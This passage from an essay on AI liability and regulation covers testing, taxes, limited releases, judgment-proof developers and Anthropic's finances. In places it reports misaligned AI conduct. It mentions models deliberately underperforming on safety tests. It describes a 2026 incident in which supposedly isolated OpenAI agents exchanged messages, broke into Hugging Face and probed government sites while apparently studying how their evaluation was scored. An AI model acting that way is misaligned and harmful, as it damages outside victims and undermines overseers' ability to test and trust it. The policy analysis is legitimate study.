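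To avoid these problems, a regulator could test systems before release and base the payment on the results. But Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that tests of AI cannot play the role that crash tests play for cars. If a car protects its passengers at 50 km/h, physics implies that it will also protect them at lower speeds. No comparable theory connects a language model's test results to its later behaviour. They imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, and still explain how to build a bomb to a child who phrases the question differently.

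Tests can still be useful. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that regulators learn a great deal from drug trials, even though approved drugs have side effects that nobody can explain. A large random sample of real conversations could likewise show how often a model fails, even if nobody knows why. But the sample has to resemble future use, and users find new tasks while attackers look for requests that the testers missed.

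The main concern about tests for dangerous abilities in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is that failing a task proves a model is safe only if the task is a necessary step towards the real danger and the testers brought out everything the model can do. The model might also underperform deliberately. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for harm that an AI system causes on its own. If a tax depended on such tests, some developers that should pay $15 billion would pay only $3 billion.

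### Who discovered the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a harm can be known before the developer learns that its system probably caused it. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

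Outsiders took longer to find out how the attack had happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Even with the agents' messages to study, METR could conclude only that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

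The cause of this attack was fairly easy to prove. The victim, Hugging Face, is a technology company that noticed the attack quickly, and the developer, OpenAI, investigated and published its findings. But the link between the attack and its source came from OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept fewer records or stayed silent, Hugging Face might have known only that someone had broken in.

Some of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI warned may not have noticed the agents' activity themselves, and those would have depended on OpenAI even more. In September, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the agents had also probed US government websites during the summer.

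Establishing legal responsibility takes even longer. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. To prove these allegations, California would need evidence of what OpenAI knew and which safeguards would have been adequate. Hugging Face would not need such evidence to show that OpenAI's agents had broken in. But a payment for Hugging Face's losses might be small compared with the danger to the public that California alleges.

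### Remedies that improve the evidence

Compulsory incident reporting would give regulators facts that only the developer knows, but a developer that reports an incident may be supplying evidence against itself. If a report raises the chance of proof from 40% to 90%, and the developer would lose $300 billion if the harm were proven, then reporting after the harm has occurred costs it $150 billion on average. If the regulator detects one concealed incident in four, the fine for concealment must exceed $600 billion to make reporting worthwhile. A government could encourage reporting by promising to keep the reports out of court. Regulators would then learn more about the dangers, but victims would find it no easier to collect compensation.

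Better records would help establish what caused a harm. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain from the original data through each decision to the final action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Blycha and colleagues propose a register linking AI systems to the people or companies responsible for them. This could help a court when several companies' agents are involved, although an attacker could still use unregistered agents. The register has not yet been tested in practice, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question.

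Records of what an agent did may not show whether the developer was careful. To judge that, a regulator needs audits of the company's work or evaluators inside it, as Anthropic promised in September. Embedded evaluators could see that a company had skipped a test or ignored a warning, which a later audit might miss. But their observations can count as proof only if they are free to report them and to testify. Their evidence will also carry less weight if the company can fire them.

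Barnett and Thiergart would put the burden of proof on the developer, so the regulator would not have to prove danger. Companies that rely on safety tests would have to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and would have to stop development if the justification was inadequate. But Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule could stop work on the most capable systems altogether.

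The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 changes the burden of proof less drastically. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

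The presumption about undisclosed evidence gives developers less to gain from hiding logs. But a company has to disclose only the evidence it has, so a developer that never kept logs may have nothing to hand over. The presumption therefore works best alongside a duty to keep records. The directive also leaves out many of the harms discussed here, because only individuals can claim under it, for losses such as injury or damage to their property. A company like Hugging Face would need another legal basis.

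Presumptions can also make developers pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose a presumption raises q from 40% to 70%, but also creates a 1% chance that the developer has to pay $300 billion for someone else's accident, whether or not it takes care. These mistaken awards cost it $3 billion on average. The developer now expects to lose $3.5 billion without care and $1.1 billion with it, so it does not deploy, and society loses the gain from careful deployment. Good records could help the developer rebut the presumption and avoid some of these mistakes, which gives it a reason to keep such records.

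## Could the regulator ask the developer how risky its system is?

Even with good records and embedded evaluators, a regulator may not be able to tell how dangerous a system is before it causes harm. The developer usually has a better idea than anyone else, so the regulator could ask it to estimate the risk and charge it accordingly. But the developer will know that a higher estimate means a higher charge, which gives it a reason to understate the risk.

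Suppose the regulator taxes expected harm by multiplying $300 billion by the probability the developer reports. In the running example, a careful developer whose tests show a 10% risk would owe $30 billion if it reported that risk, and would have to cancel the launch. If it reported 1% instead, it would pay $3 billion, deploy the system and keep $1 billion.

Economists call a scheme incentive compatible if every developer does best by telling the truth. A tax that depends only on the developer's report is not incentive compatible unless it is the same for every report. All developers value permission to deploy equally, whatever their risk, so they all give whichever report carries the lowest tax. To get different reports from safe and risky developers, the regulator has to attach consequences that the two groups value differently. One option is a bill due only if harm occurs, because developers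 with riskier systems expect to pay more. Another is a test, because a developer that knows its system is dangerous expects to fail.

### A model of testing and release

The developer may also be sincere but too optimistic. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that thinks its system is safer than the regulator does, when the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. They have revised the paper several times since 2023, and this section describes the May 2026 version.

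A developer has built a system and can release it in two periods, which stand for the short run and the long run. The developer charges users as much as the system is worth to them, so it captures the whole benefit. But each additional user causes some harm to everyone, for instance by making fraud easier or politics more polarised.

Let b be the benefit to a user, N the number of people, and h the expected harm that each additional user does to each person. Society gains from a release if b is at least (N + χ)h, where χ is 1 if the developer suffers the harm like anyone else and 0 if it does not. The developer counts only the harm to itself, χh. If there are 100 people and the system is worth $50 to each user, society should accept an h of up to about 50 cents, while a developer with χ = 1 would accept up to $50. The gap widens if users overlook harm to themselves, because the developer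 can then charge them more than the system is worth.

Instead of releasing the system to everyone, the developer can first release it to a limited number of users, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing. A test with m users produces useful information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes success certain and α is between 0 and 1, so the first few testers add the most. After a successful test, the developer and the regulator both revise their estimates. If the system is too risky to release at once, a small test is always worthwhile, and the best number of testers is

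m = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ is the expected future gain from the information divided by the net loss from exposing one more user now.

Suppose κ is a tenth of the population and α is one half. If the ratio Λ is 0.1 for society, the best test covers 2.5% of the population and has a 50% chance of success. The developer's ratio is higher because the developer ignores the harm to others and expects good news. If its ratio is 0.16, it tests on 6.4% of the population. A developer left to itself therefore releases some systems that it should have tested, and when it does test, it exposes too many people.

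Guerreiro and colleagues note that many people doubted companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos AI system in April 2026, as an example of what their model predicts.

### Why taxes fail when beliefs differ

A tax equal to the realised harm has the same effect as strict liability, but if the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less than society thinks it will. Suppose the developer in the running example is fully liable for harm but believes that every risk is a fifth of what society thinks. It expects to make 10 − 3 = 7 without precautions and 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 with them, so it skips them.

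This seems to contradict the earlier claim that a perfect contract lets the developer act on its own estimate, but the two cases differ in whose estimate deserves more trust. If the developer is optimistic because it knows its system well, society should want it to use that knowledge. Guerreiro and colleagues assume instead that the developer and society simply disagree, and that neither changes its mind on learning what the other thinks. They then judge every outcome by society's beliefs.

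The regulator could avoid the developer's optimism by taxing expected harm according to its own estimate. But an optimistic developer also underestimates the harm that it will suffer itself, and the tax has to correct for this. If society's estimate is hₛ and the developer's is h_d, the right tax per user in the second period is

N·hₛ + χ(hₛ − h_d).

Suppose that, in the population of 100, χ is 1, society expects a harm of 40 cents per person and the developer expects 10 cents. The tax should then be $40.30 per user. If the developer claims to share society's estimate, the tax falls to $40. The developer therefore gains by exaggerating the risk, whereas under the simple tax on reported risk it gained by understating the risk.

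The saving is small in this example. But an optimistic developer values testing too highly, because it is too confident that a test will clear its system, and the first-period tax has to correct for this as well. That correction gives the developer a second reason to feign pessimism, even if it suffers none of the harm itself.

A regulator that cannot observe beliefs could charge every developer the same rate per user. This works in the second period, when the rate can be zero if the system should go ahead and equal to the full price if it should not. In the first period, developers hold different beliefs, so under a single rate the most optimistic will still test on too many people and others on too few. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax can do better if it takes all the revenue of any developer that departs from the right number of testers, which effectively makes the tax a quota.

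### Limits that do not depend on beliefs

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set limits directly, in two stages. If the regulator expects little harm, it permits a full release immediately. Otherwise it permits only a test and caps the number of users at the level that is best for society. After the test, it either permits a full release or requires the developer to withdraw the system.

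In the model, the limit achieves the best outcome without anyone having to report a belief. Every developer wants to go at least as far as the limit allows, so they all stop there, however optimistic they are.

The result therefore depends on no developer being more cautious than society. A developer more pessimistic than the regulator might test on too few people or abandon a useful system, and a limit cannot make it do more. The same would happen if users gained much more than they paid, as in the earlier example where full liability drove out a careful developer. The model excludes this case by assuming that the developer captures the whole benefit to users.

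The developer must also be able to withdraw the system after the test. If it cannot, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, the regulator has only one decision to make and should permit the release only if the expected benefit already exceeds the expected harm.

The regulator must also know how much users value the system and how informative a test of each size would be, and everyone has to see the results. A limited release avoids some weaknesses of laboratory tests because real users choose their own requests, but it could miss a danger that appears only when millions of people use the system. In the model, harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small release gives a fair picture of a large one.

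Guerreiro and colleagues expect liability to work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. They do not claim that limits are always better than liability.

### How the result changed between versions

The regulator in the 2026 model deals with a system that already exists. In the December 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues also let the developer choose how novel its system would be. More novel systems are more useful, but their effects are less certain. Approval alone then fails, because the developer builds a more novel system than society would want. The developer knows that the regulator will block a system that turns out badly, but if the system passes, the developer keeps the benefit and bears only a small share of the remaining harm.

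Full liability would solve this problem without compulsory testing. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer that cannot pay more than its revenue. Suppose each user pays $50, and the system has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of doing $1,000 of harm per user. The expected harm is $100 per user, so society should not release the system untested. But the developer would pay at most $50 per user if harm occurred, an expected payment of only $5, so it releases the system untested.

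A compulsory test changes the developer's calculation. If the test reveals the $1,000 harm, the developer would lose all its revenue by releasing the system, so any harm that it suffers itself makes withdrawal the better choice. If the test reveals a harm of $20, the developer can pay in full and still make a profit, and society gains too. Testing combined with capped liability therefore leads to the right choices about novelty and release whenever a test is worth doing. When immediate release would be better, the test causes an unnecessary delay. Guerreiro and colleagues think the loss from this delay is small, because a test is short compared with the time a system stays in use, so they describe the policy as close to optimal.

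Guerreiro and colleagues introduced disagreement about risk later. In their September 2024 revision, they concluded that taxes which correct for different beliefs are too complex to use. They recommended testing and approval, but warned that developers could still choose too much novelty. The regulator could threaten to reject any system that was not exactly as novel as society wanted, but developers would not believe the threat, because the regulator would do better to approve a useful system once it had been built.

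The 2024 revision also shows that testing can raise the level of novelty that is best for society. In one numerical example, that level is 0.16 if society has to release the system untested and 10.7 if it can test first. An unregulated developer would choose 0.6.

By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had removed the choice of novelty from their model and reported that testing and approval achieved the social optimum. The mechanism had changed little since 2024, when they found that it produced the right decisions about testing and release for a system of any given novelty. The latest result is therefore useful to a regulator assessing a finished system, but the earlier warning still applies to one that wants to influence what developers build next.

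### Rewarding developers for investigating the risk

Developers can also choose how much to find out about their systems' risks. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) begins with a 2019 case in which a California court ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with the dangers of lead paint. The company had sold the paint decades earlier, and the court reasoned that the company knew or should have known it was dangerous.

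In the model, a firm starts with a private estimate of how likely its product is to be dangerous. It can pay for research that gradually reveals whether the product is dangerous, before launching or abandoning it. The regulator can penalise the firm only if the product causes damage, and only up to a fixed cap. After the damage, the regulator sees how strong the firm's evidence of safety was at launch, but it never sees the firm's original estimate.

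The obvious policy is to impose the maximum penalty every time. Let L be the damage, l the cap, π the firm's profit from a launch and B the benefit to society before any damage. Poggi and Strulovici prove that under this policy the firm demands too little evidence before launching if

l/π < L/B.

In other words, the ratio of the developer's maximum penalty to its profit has to be smaller than the ratio of the damage to society's benefit. In the running example, suppose the courts can collect $100 billion of the $300 billion in damage, and the launch is worth $10 billion both to the developer and to society. The condition holds, because the first ratio is 10 and the second is 30. It would still hold if society's benefit were anything below $30 billion, so a developer may investigate too little even if society gains almost three times as much from a launch as the developer does.

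Without further research, the developer would break even on a launch with a 10% chance of damage, while society would break even at 3.3%, so the developer would accept too much risk. It also has less reason than society to do the research, because discovering a danger in time saves the developer $100 billion and society $300 billion.

Poggi and Strulovici show that reducing the penalty for firms that had strong evidence of safety can lead firms to investigate more than they would under a uniform maximum penalty. But a firm benefits from the reduction only if its product causes damage, so the benefit may be very small if accidents are rare.

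In the running example, being able to tell after an accident whether the developer took care helps a court only a little. If the court imposes the same penalty either way, the developer takes care only if courts can collect more than $150 billion. If the court waives the penalty for careful developers, that threshold falls to $120 billion. When courts can collect at most $100 billion, even a complete waiver is not enough, because the developer expects to make $5 billion without care and $4 billion with it. Poggi and Strulovici allow the penalty to become a payment to the developer, but the payment would have to exceed $100 billion to outweigh that $1 billion difference, because a careful developer has only a 1% chance of receiving it. No legislature is likely to pay a company that much after an accident.

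### Which requirements can tests enforce?

A developer also reveals something about its system when it decides whether to take a test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that sees only a system's results on a limited sample of cases, so a bad system may pass or a good one fail by chance. To enter the market, each company pays a fee and chooses a licence that lets it earn more if its results are good.

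Suppose the fee is $1 million and a pass is worth $2 million. A company with a 40% chance of passing expects to lose $200,000, so it stays out, while one with a 60% chance expects to gain $200,000 and enters. The regulator does not have to ask either company how good its system is.

Singh and colleagues want licences under which a company expects to gain if and only if it meets the requirement. They prove that such licences exist only if the systems that fail the requirement form a closed, convex set. Closed means roughly that borderline cases count as failures. Convex means that any random mixture of two failing systems also fails.

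Many sensible requirements lack this property. Suppose a model has to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests and answer more than 90% of ordinary ones properly. Model A refuses every dangerous request but answers only 82% of ordinary ones properly. Model B answers every ordinary request properly but refuses only 82% of dangerous ones. Both models fail, but a company that sends each request to A or B at random scores 91% on both measures and passes.

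But under any licence, the mixture's expected income is the average of what A and B would earn, so if neither would earn enough to cover the fee, the mixture won't either. The regulator must therefore either make entry worthwhile for a company with one of the failing models or keep out a company that meets the requirement.

The same difficulty affects most checklists, as well as rules that judge a model by how well it treats the worst-served group. The regulator could count every mixture of failing models as a failure, but this would exclude some companies that comply. A minimum for the average of the two scores would be enforceable, but it would let good answers to ordinary requests make up for a failure to refuse dangerous ones.

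The scheme also relies on companies knowing their own chances of passing. A company that has a 40% chance but believes it has a 60% chance will pay the fee and enter. Sincere optimism weakens liability in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, and it would weaken these licences too.

### Would risky developers choose the strict track?

A regulator could let developers choose between two tracks. On a fast track, a developer would release its system immediately and pay for any harm. On a test track, it would go through a limited release first and owe no damages afterwards. Suppose a release is worth $20 billion before subtracting damages or the cost of the test track, which is $9 billion in testing, delay and lost sales. The harm, if it occurs, is again $300 billion.

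| Developer | Bill it expects on the fast track ($ billion) | Cost of the test track ($ billion) | Track it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, can pay in full | 3 | 9 | Fast |
| 10% risk, can pay in full | 30 | 9 | Test |
| 10% risk, believes the risk is 2% | 6 | 9 | Fast |
| 10% risk, victims can prove one case in four | 7.5 | 9 | Fast |
| 10% risk, can pay only $50 billion | 5 | 9 | Fast |

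The menu works for the two developers that know their risk and expect to pay for all the harm they cause. The other three choose the fast track, although they are as dangerous as the developer that chooses the test track. A developer chooses the test track only if its own estimate of the risk, multiplied by the chance of proof and the amount it can pay, exceeds the cost of testing.

Cheaper testing would help. If the test track cost $4 billion, all four risky developers would choose it and the safe one would still choose the fast track. But the regulator would need to know a lot about developers to set the cost correctly, which for these five means between $3 billion and $5 billion.

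Poggi and Strulovici give another reason to doubt the value of a menu. When firms pay only after damage, a regulator can use a single schedule of penalties, based on the firm's evidence, to achieve anything reasonable that a menu would. If two firms launched on the same evidence but faced different penalties, the one facing the higher penalty would misreport its risk to get the lower one. The penalty therefore has to depend on the evidence alone, and the firm's report about its risk adds nothing. Such a schedule also leads firms that think their products are riskier to gather more evidence before they launch, as the regulator would want.

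This result does not cover tracks that cost firms money whether or not harm occurs, and such tracks may lead safer firms to do more testing than dangerous ones. Poggi and Strulovici give an example in which the regulator charges a fee at launch that depends on the firm's evidence. The firm with the safe product gathers more evidence because it expects the research to go well, while the firm with the dangerous product launches on weaker evidence. A track that offered lower fees in return for demanding tests might likewise attract the developers that needed the tests least.

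The regulator could assign the tracks itself, as it does in Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage policy. It would then have to rely on its own estimate of the risk, without whatever it might have learned from the developers' choices.

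## What changes when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay?

One of the developers that avoided the test track knew its risk and expected the courts to find against it. It still chose the fast track because it could pay only $50 billion of a $300 billion bill. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the term for firms with too few assets to cover their potential liabilities, which caps what they can lose. A company with $50 billion could pay for most accidents in full, so it is judgment-proof only when the damages exceed that amount.

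*The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers, 1983) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) show how a company's choices change when it could cause more harm than it can pay for.

### How a cap on payment reduces care

Let A be the developer's assets and H the harm, with A smaller than H. If the developer spends x on care, the probability of harm is p(x), which falls as x rises, but by less and less. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. It therefore wants the developer to keep spending until

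−p′(x)·H = 1,

which means that the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The developer can lose only A, so it minimises x + p(x)A and stops where

−p′(x)·A = 1.

Since A is smaller than H, the developer stops sooner.

Suppose the risk is 5% without precautions and every $2.5 billion spent on them halves it. If the harm is $300 billion, the socially optimal spending is about $5.1 billion, which lowers the risk to 1.2%. A developer with $100 billion spends only $1.2 billion and accepts a risk of 3.6%. With this relationship between spending and risk, a developer that can pay for a third of the harm runs three times the socially optimal risk. A developer with less than about $72 billion takes no precautions.

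In the running example, the developer takes either full care or none. If its assets are A billion dollars, it expects 10 − 0.05A billion without care and 4 − 0.01A billion with it, so, as before, it takes care only if its assets exceed $150 billion. With assets of $100 billion, it skips the precautions and society loses $5 billion. The effect is the same as if the developer could pay in full but victims could prove only one case in three. But raising the award would not help here, because a developer that has already lost everything cannot pay more.

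Shavell also found that judgment-proof companies take on too many risky activities, even when they are careful. In the running example, a developer with $200 billion takes care. Suppose it has another system with the same risks and cost of care, but revenue of only $8.5 billion. Deploying this system carefully would lose society $0.5 billion (8.5 − 6 − 3 = −0.5). But the developer expects to pay only $2 billion of the $3 billion in expected harm, so it expects a profit of $0.5 billion and deploys the system.

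The cap also removes the developer's financial reason to make a disaster smaller if the harm would still exceed what it can pay. Consider a shutdown mechanism that would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion. A developer with $100 billion would lose everything in either case, so it would gain nothing financially from the mechanism.

Under a negligence rule, assets of $120 billion are enough to make care worthwhile, because a careful developer pays no damages. But that also gives the developer no reason to worry about the 1% risk that remains. It would deploy a system with revenue of $7 billion and keep $1 billion after the cost of care, even though society would lose $2 billion.

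### Gambling with other people's losses

A judgment-proof company may prefer a more dangerous project to a safer one. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes the same incentive in companies with large debts. If a risky project succeeds, the shareholders keep the gains left after repaying the lenders, but if it fails badly, the lenders bear the losses that exceed the shareholders' stake. Shareholders may therefore choose a risky project over a safe one even when the risky one is worth less overall, which economists call risk-shifting.

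Suppose a developer with $20 billion is considering a rushed release that has an even chance of earning $30 billion or causing $50 billion of harm. There are no other benefits, so society loses $10 billion on average. The developer can pay for only $20 billion of the harm, so it expects to gain $5 billion. If it had $50 billion, it would expect to lose $10 billion and would not release the system.

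Lenders know about this temptation and can respond by charging more interest or limiting risky projects in the loan terms, so borrowers bear at least some of the consequences. Most people whom an AI system might harm never negotiate with its developer, so they cannot demand similar protections.

Risk-shifting can affect how a developer designs a system as well as whether it releases it. Suppose a developer with $100 billion can give each group of customers a separate version, which limits the damage from any one fault, or give everyone the same version, so that a single fault affects them all. The separate versions have a 15% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the common version has a 5% chance of causing $300 billion. The expected harm is $15 billion in both cases, but the developer can pay at most $100 billion, so it expects to pay $15 billion for the first design and only $5 billion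 for the second. It would still favour the common version if a fault caused $900 billion of harm, which would triple the expected harm to $45 billion.

### When care costs the developer less

A company whose assets are worth less than the harm it could cause does not always take too little care. In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990), Beard pointed out that a company usually pays for precautions out of the same assets that victims would otherwise claim. If an accident bankrupts the company, its owners are no worse off for having spent that money, and the victims bear the cost because they have less to collect.

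Limited liability can even lead a developer to take too much care. Suppose a developer has $80 billion and could cause $90 billion of harm. Spending $10 billion on precautions would reduce the risk from 60% to 50%. This would prevent only $9 billion of expected harm, so the precautions are not worthwhile for society. Without them, the developer has a 40% chance of keeping its $80 billion, which is worth $32 billion on average. With them, it has a 50% chance of keeping the remaining $70 billion, which is worth $35 billion, so it takes the precautions.

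Beard's effect is large only when an accident is likely. In the running example, the risk with care is 1%, so the developer discounts the $6 billion cost of precautions by 1%, and the assets needed to make care worthwhile fall from $150 billion to $148.5 billion. The effect would matter more in the AI Futures Project's scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on would reduce that chance to 51%. A company that expected the catastrophe to ruin it would then bear less than half the expected cost of the safety work. Few developers would release a system if they believed the risk was that high, so the effect probably does little to reassure a regulator worried about rare disasters.

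### How companies can make themselves judgment-proof

So far we have assumed that the developer's assets are fixed, but a company can choose to have less to lose, for instance by borrowing. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) models an entrepreneur who can finance a dangerous business with senior debt, which is repaid before accident victims receive anything.

Suppose the developer in the running example has $160 billion and no debts. It takes care because it expects to make $2.4 billion with care and $2 billion without it. Now it borrows $60 billion, pledges its assets as security and pays the money out to its shareholders. If an accident happens, the lenders take their $60 billion first and the victims can collect only $100 billion. The shareholders now do better if the developer doesn't take care, and expect to make $5 billion. Borrowing raises their expected profit by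 $2.6 billion, while society goes from gaining $1 billion to losing $5 billion. Courts can sometimes reverse payments to shareholders that leave a company unable to meet its debts, but this is harder to justify years before the accident, when there are no victims yet.

One response is to pay victims before lenders. In the example, an accident would then leave the lenders with nothing, so they would demand about $63 billion in repayment to cover a 5% risk. Shareholders would expect to make only $2 billion, less than they could make without debt, so borrowing would no longer benefit them. But if the company had to borrow for some other reason, the larger repayment would leave shareholders with a smaller stake to protect, giving them less reason to take care.

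Che and Spier find this tension more generally. For a given amount of borrowing, senior debt gives the entrepreneur better incentives than junior debt or selling shares to outsiders, but it leads the entrepreneur to borrow too much. They favour a compromise that limits how much lenders can collect ahead of victims.

A company can also put dangerous work in a subsidiary. If a parent with $400 billion sets up a subsidiary with $50 billion to release the system, and the courts respect the separation, the parent can lose only the $50 billion. It then expects to make $7.5 billion from careless deployment, compared with $1 billion from careful deployment under full liability.

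### Do real companies respond this way?

The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from pollution. American law can require companies to pay for cleaning up contaminated sites, but until 1998 federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's site. Some courts held parents liable because they controlled the subsidiary, while others were more protective of parents. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court settled the question in the parents' favour, ruling that a parent had to pay only if it had run the polluting facility itself or if there were grounds for disregarding the legal separation between the two companies.

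*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this decision as a natural experiment. The decision gave parent companies new protection in the parts of the country where courts had been stricter, but changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared changes in toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two groups, using reports that plants file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They found that the stronger protection increased emissions by 5% to 9%. Production had not increased, and the plants appeared to have invested less in reducing pollution, as the theory of care predicts.

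A change of 5% to 9% is modest, but the decision removed only one source of pressure. The plants still had to obey environmental rules, and the subsidiaries could still lose their own assets. The study therefore measures the effect of limited liability while other regulation remains in place. It is weaker evidence about disasters because, unlike disasters, pollution is routine and companies know roughly how much they release.

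Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, examined whether dangerous work had moved to small companies. They compared American industries between 1967 and 1980, when lawsuits over diseases caused by workplace exposure were becoming a serious threat. Such diseases can take decades to appear, and by then a small company may have closed or paid out its profits. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%.

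This evidence is weaker than that from the Bestfoods decision because it compares industries that differed in other ways. Small companies might also have multiplied in hazardous industries because inspectors visited them less often or they were less likely to have unions. Still, both studies found effects in the direction Shavell's theory predicts.

Developers would find it hard to move the training of the most advanced AI models to companies with few assets, because the computing power costs billions of dollars. Deployment is much easier to move. A small company can build an agent on a large developer's model, sell it to hospitals or banks, and close if something goes wrong. If the courts held only the small company responsible, most of the harm would go uncompensated. If they also held the model's developer responsible, the developer would have a reason to check how its customers used the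 model.

Large technology companies also own stakes in AI developers. According to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a bdnews24 article, Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, while Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. As shareholders, they can ordinarily lose no more than they invest. If a model Google had built itself caused the same harm, Google could also lose the profits of its search business. Google and Amazon may well have invested for reasons unrelated to liability, but the arrangement still limits what victims can collect.

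California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents names OpenAI's parent, the non-profit that controls the company. Blycha and colleagues give the case title as *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*. Suing a parent helps only if the parent has wealth of its own, and much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which would lose value in any disaster that ruined the company.

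### How much could Anthropic and OpenAI pay?

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus (Form S-1) describes a leading developer's finances in unusual detail. At the end of June, the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments and $147.4 billion in total assets (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026). Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). Six months earlier, Anthropic had only $20.3 billion (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*).

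In November Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026)). It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Adding both sums to the cash it had in June gives about $237 billion. This figure is rough because it leaves out fees and everything Anthropic has earned and spent since June.

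That is more than enough for ordinary lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz*, a copyright case brought by authors, for $1.5 billion, about 1% of the cash it held the following June. But a catastrophe could cost more than the company can pay.

There is no standard estimate of the damage an AI system might do, but estimates for other disasters, real and hypothetical, give a sense of scale. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and decommissioning after the Fukushima nuclear accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Developers and governments worry that AI could help someone create a dangerous virus. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated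 in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting deaths and ill health as well as lost output.

| Loss | Size ($ billion) | Share that $237 billion of cash would cover | Share that a $1.5 trillion market value would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima accident | 190 | All | All |
| Running example | 300 | 79% | All |
| Lloyd's cyberattack scenario | 3,500 | 7% | 43% |
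| Covid-19 in the United States | 16,000 | 1.5% | 9% |

A court would probably award less than the full loss in the largest cases. Many legal systems restrict claims for lost income when the claimant suffered no injury or damage to property, and an AI developer might share the blame with a criminal who misused its model. These limits reduce what the developer owes without reducing the harm, so they widen the gap between the developer's interests and society's.

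Anthropic cannot count on insurers to cover the harm it can't pay for. It warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Victims might also have to share the cash with Anthropic's suppliers. The company disclosed $895.4 billion of contractual obligations in November, and estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without a fixed price (National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026)). Nearly all the obligations are for computing power and related infrastructure (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)).

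Suppose an accident causes $300 billion of harm and Anthropic goes bankrupt with $237 billion in cash. If victims and suppliers have equal priority, other claims of $174 billion, about a fifth of the disclosed obligations, would leave the victims with half of what they are owed. The suppliers' actual claims are uncertain because they could sell some of the computing power to other customers and Anthropic can cancel some contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, note that Anthropic can end a lease with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, while a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036.

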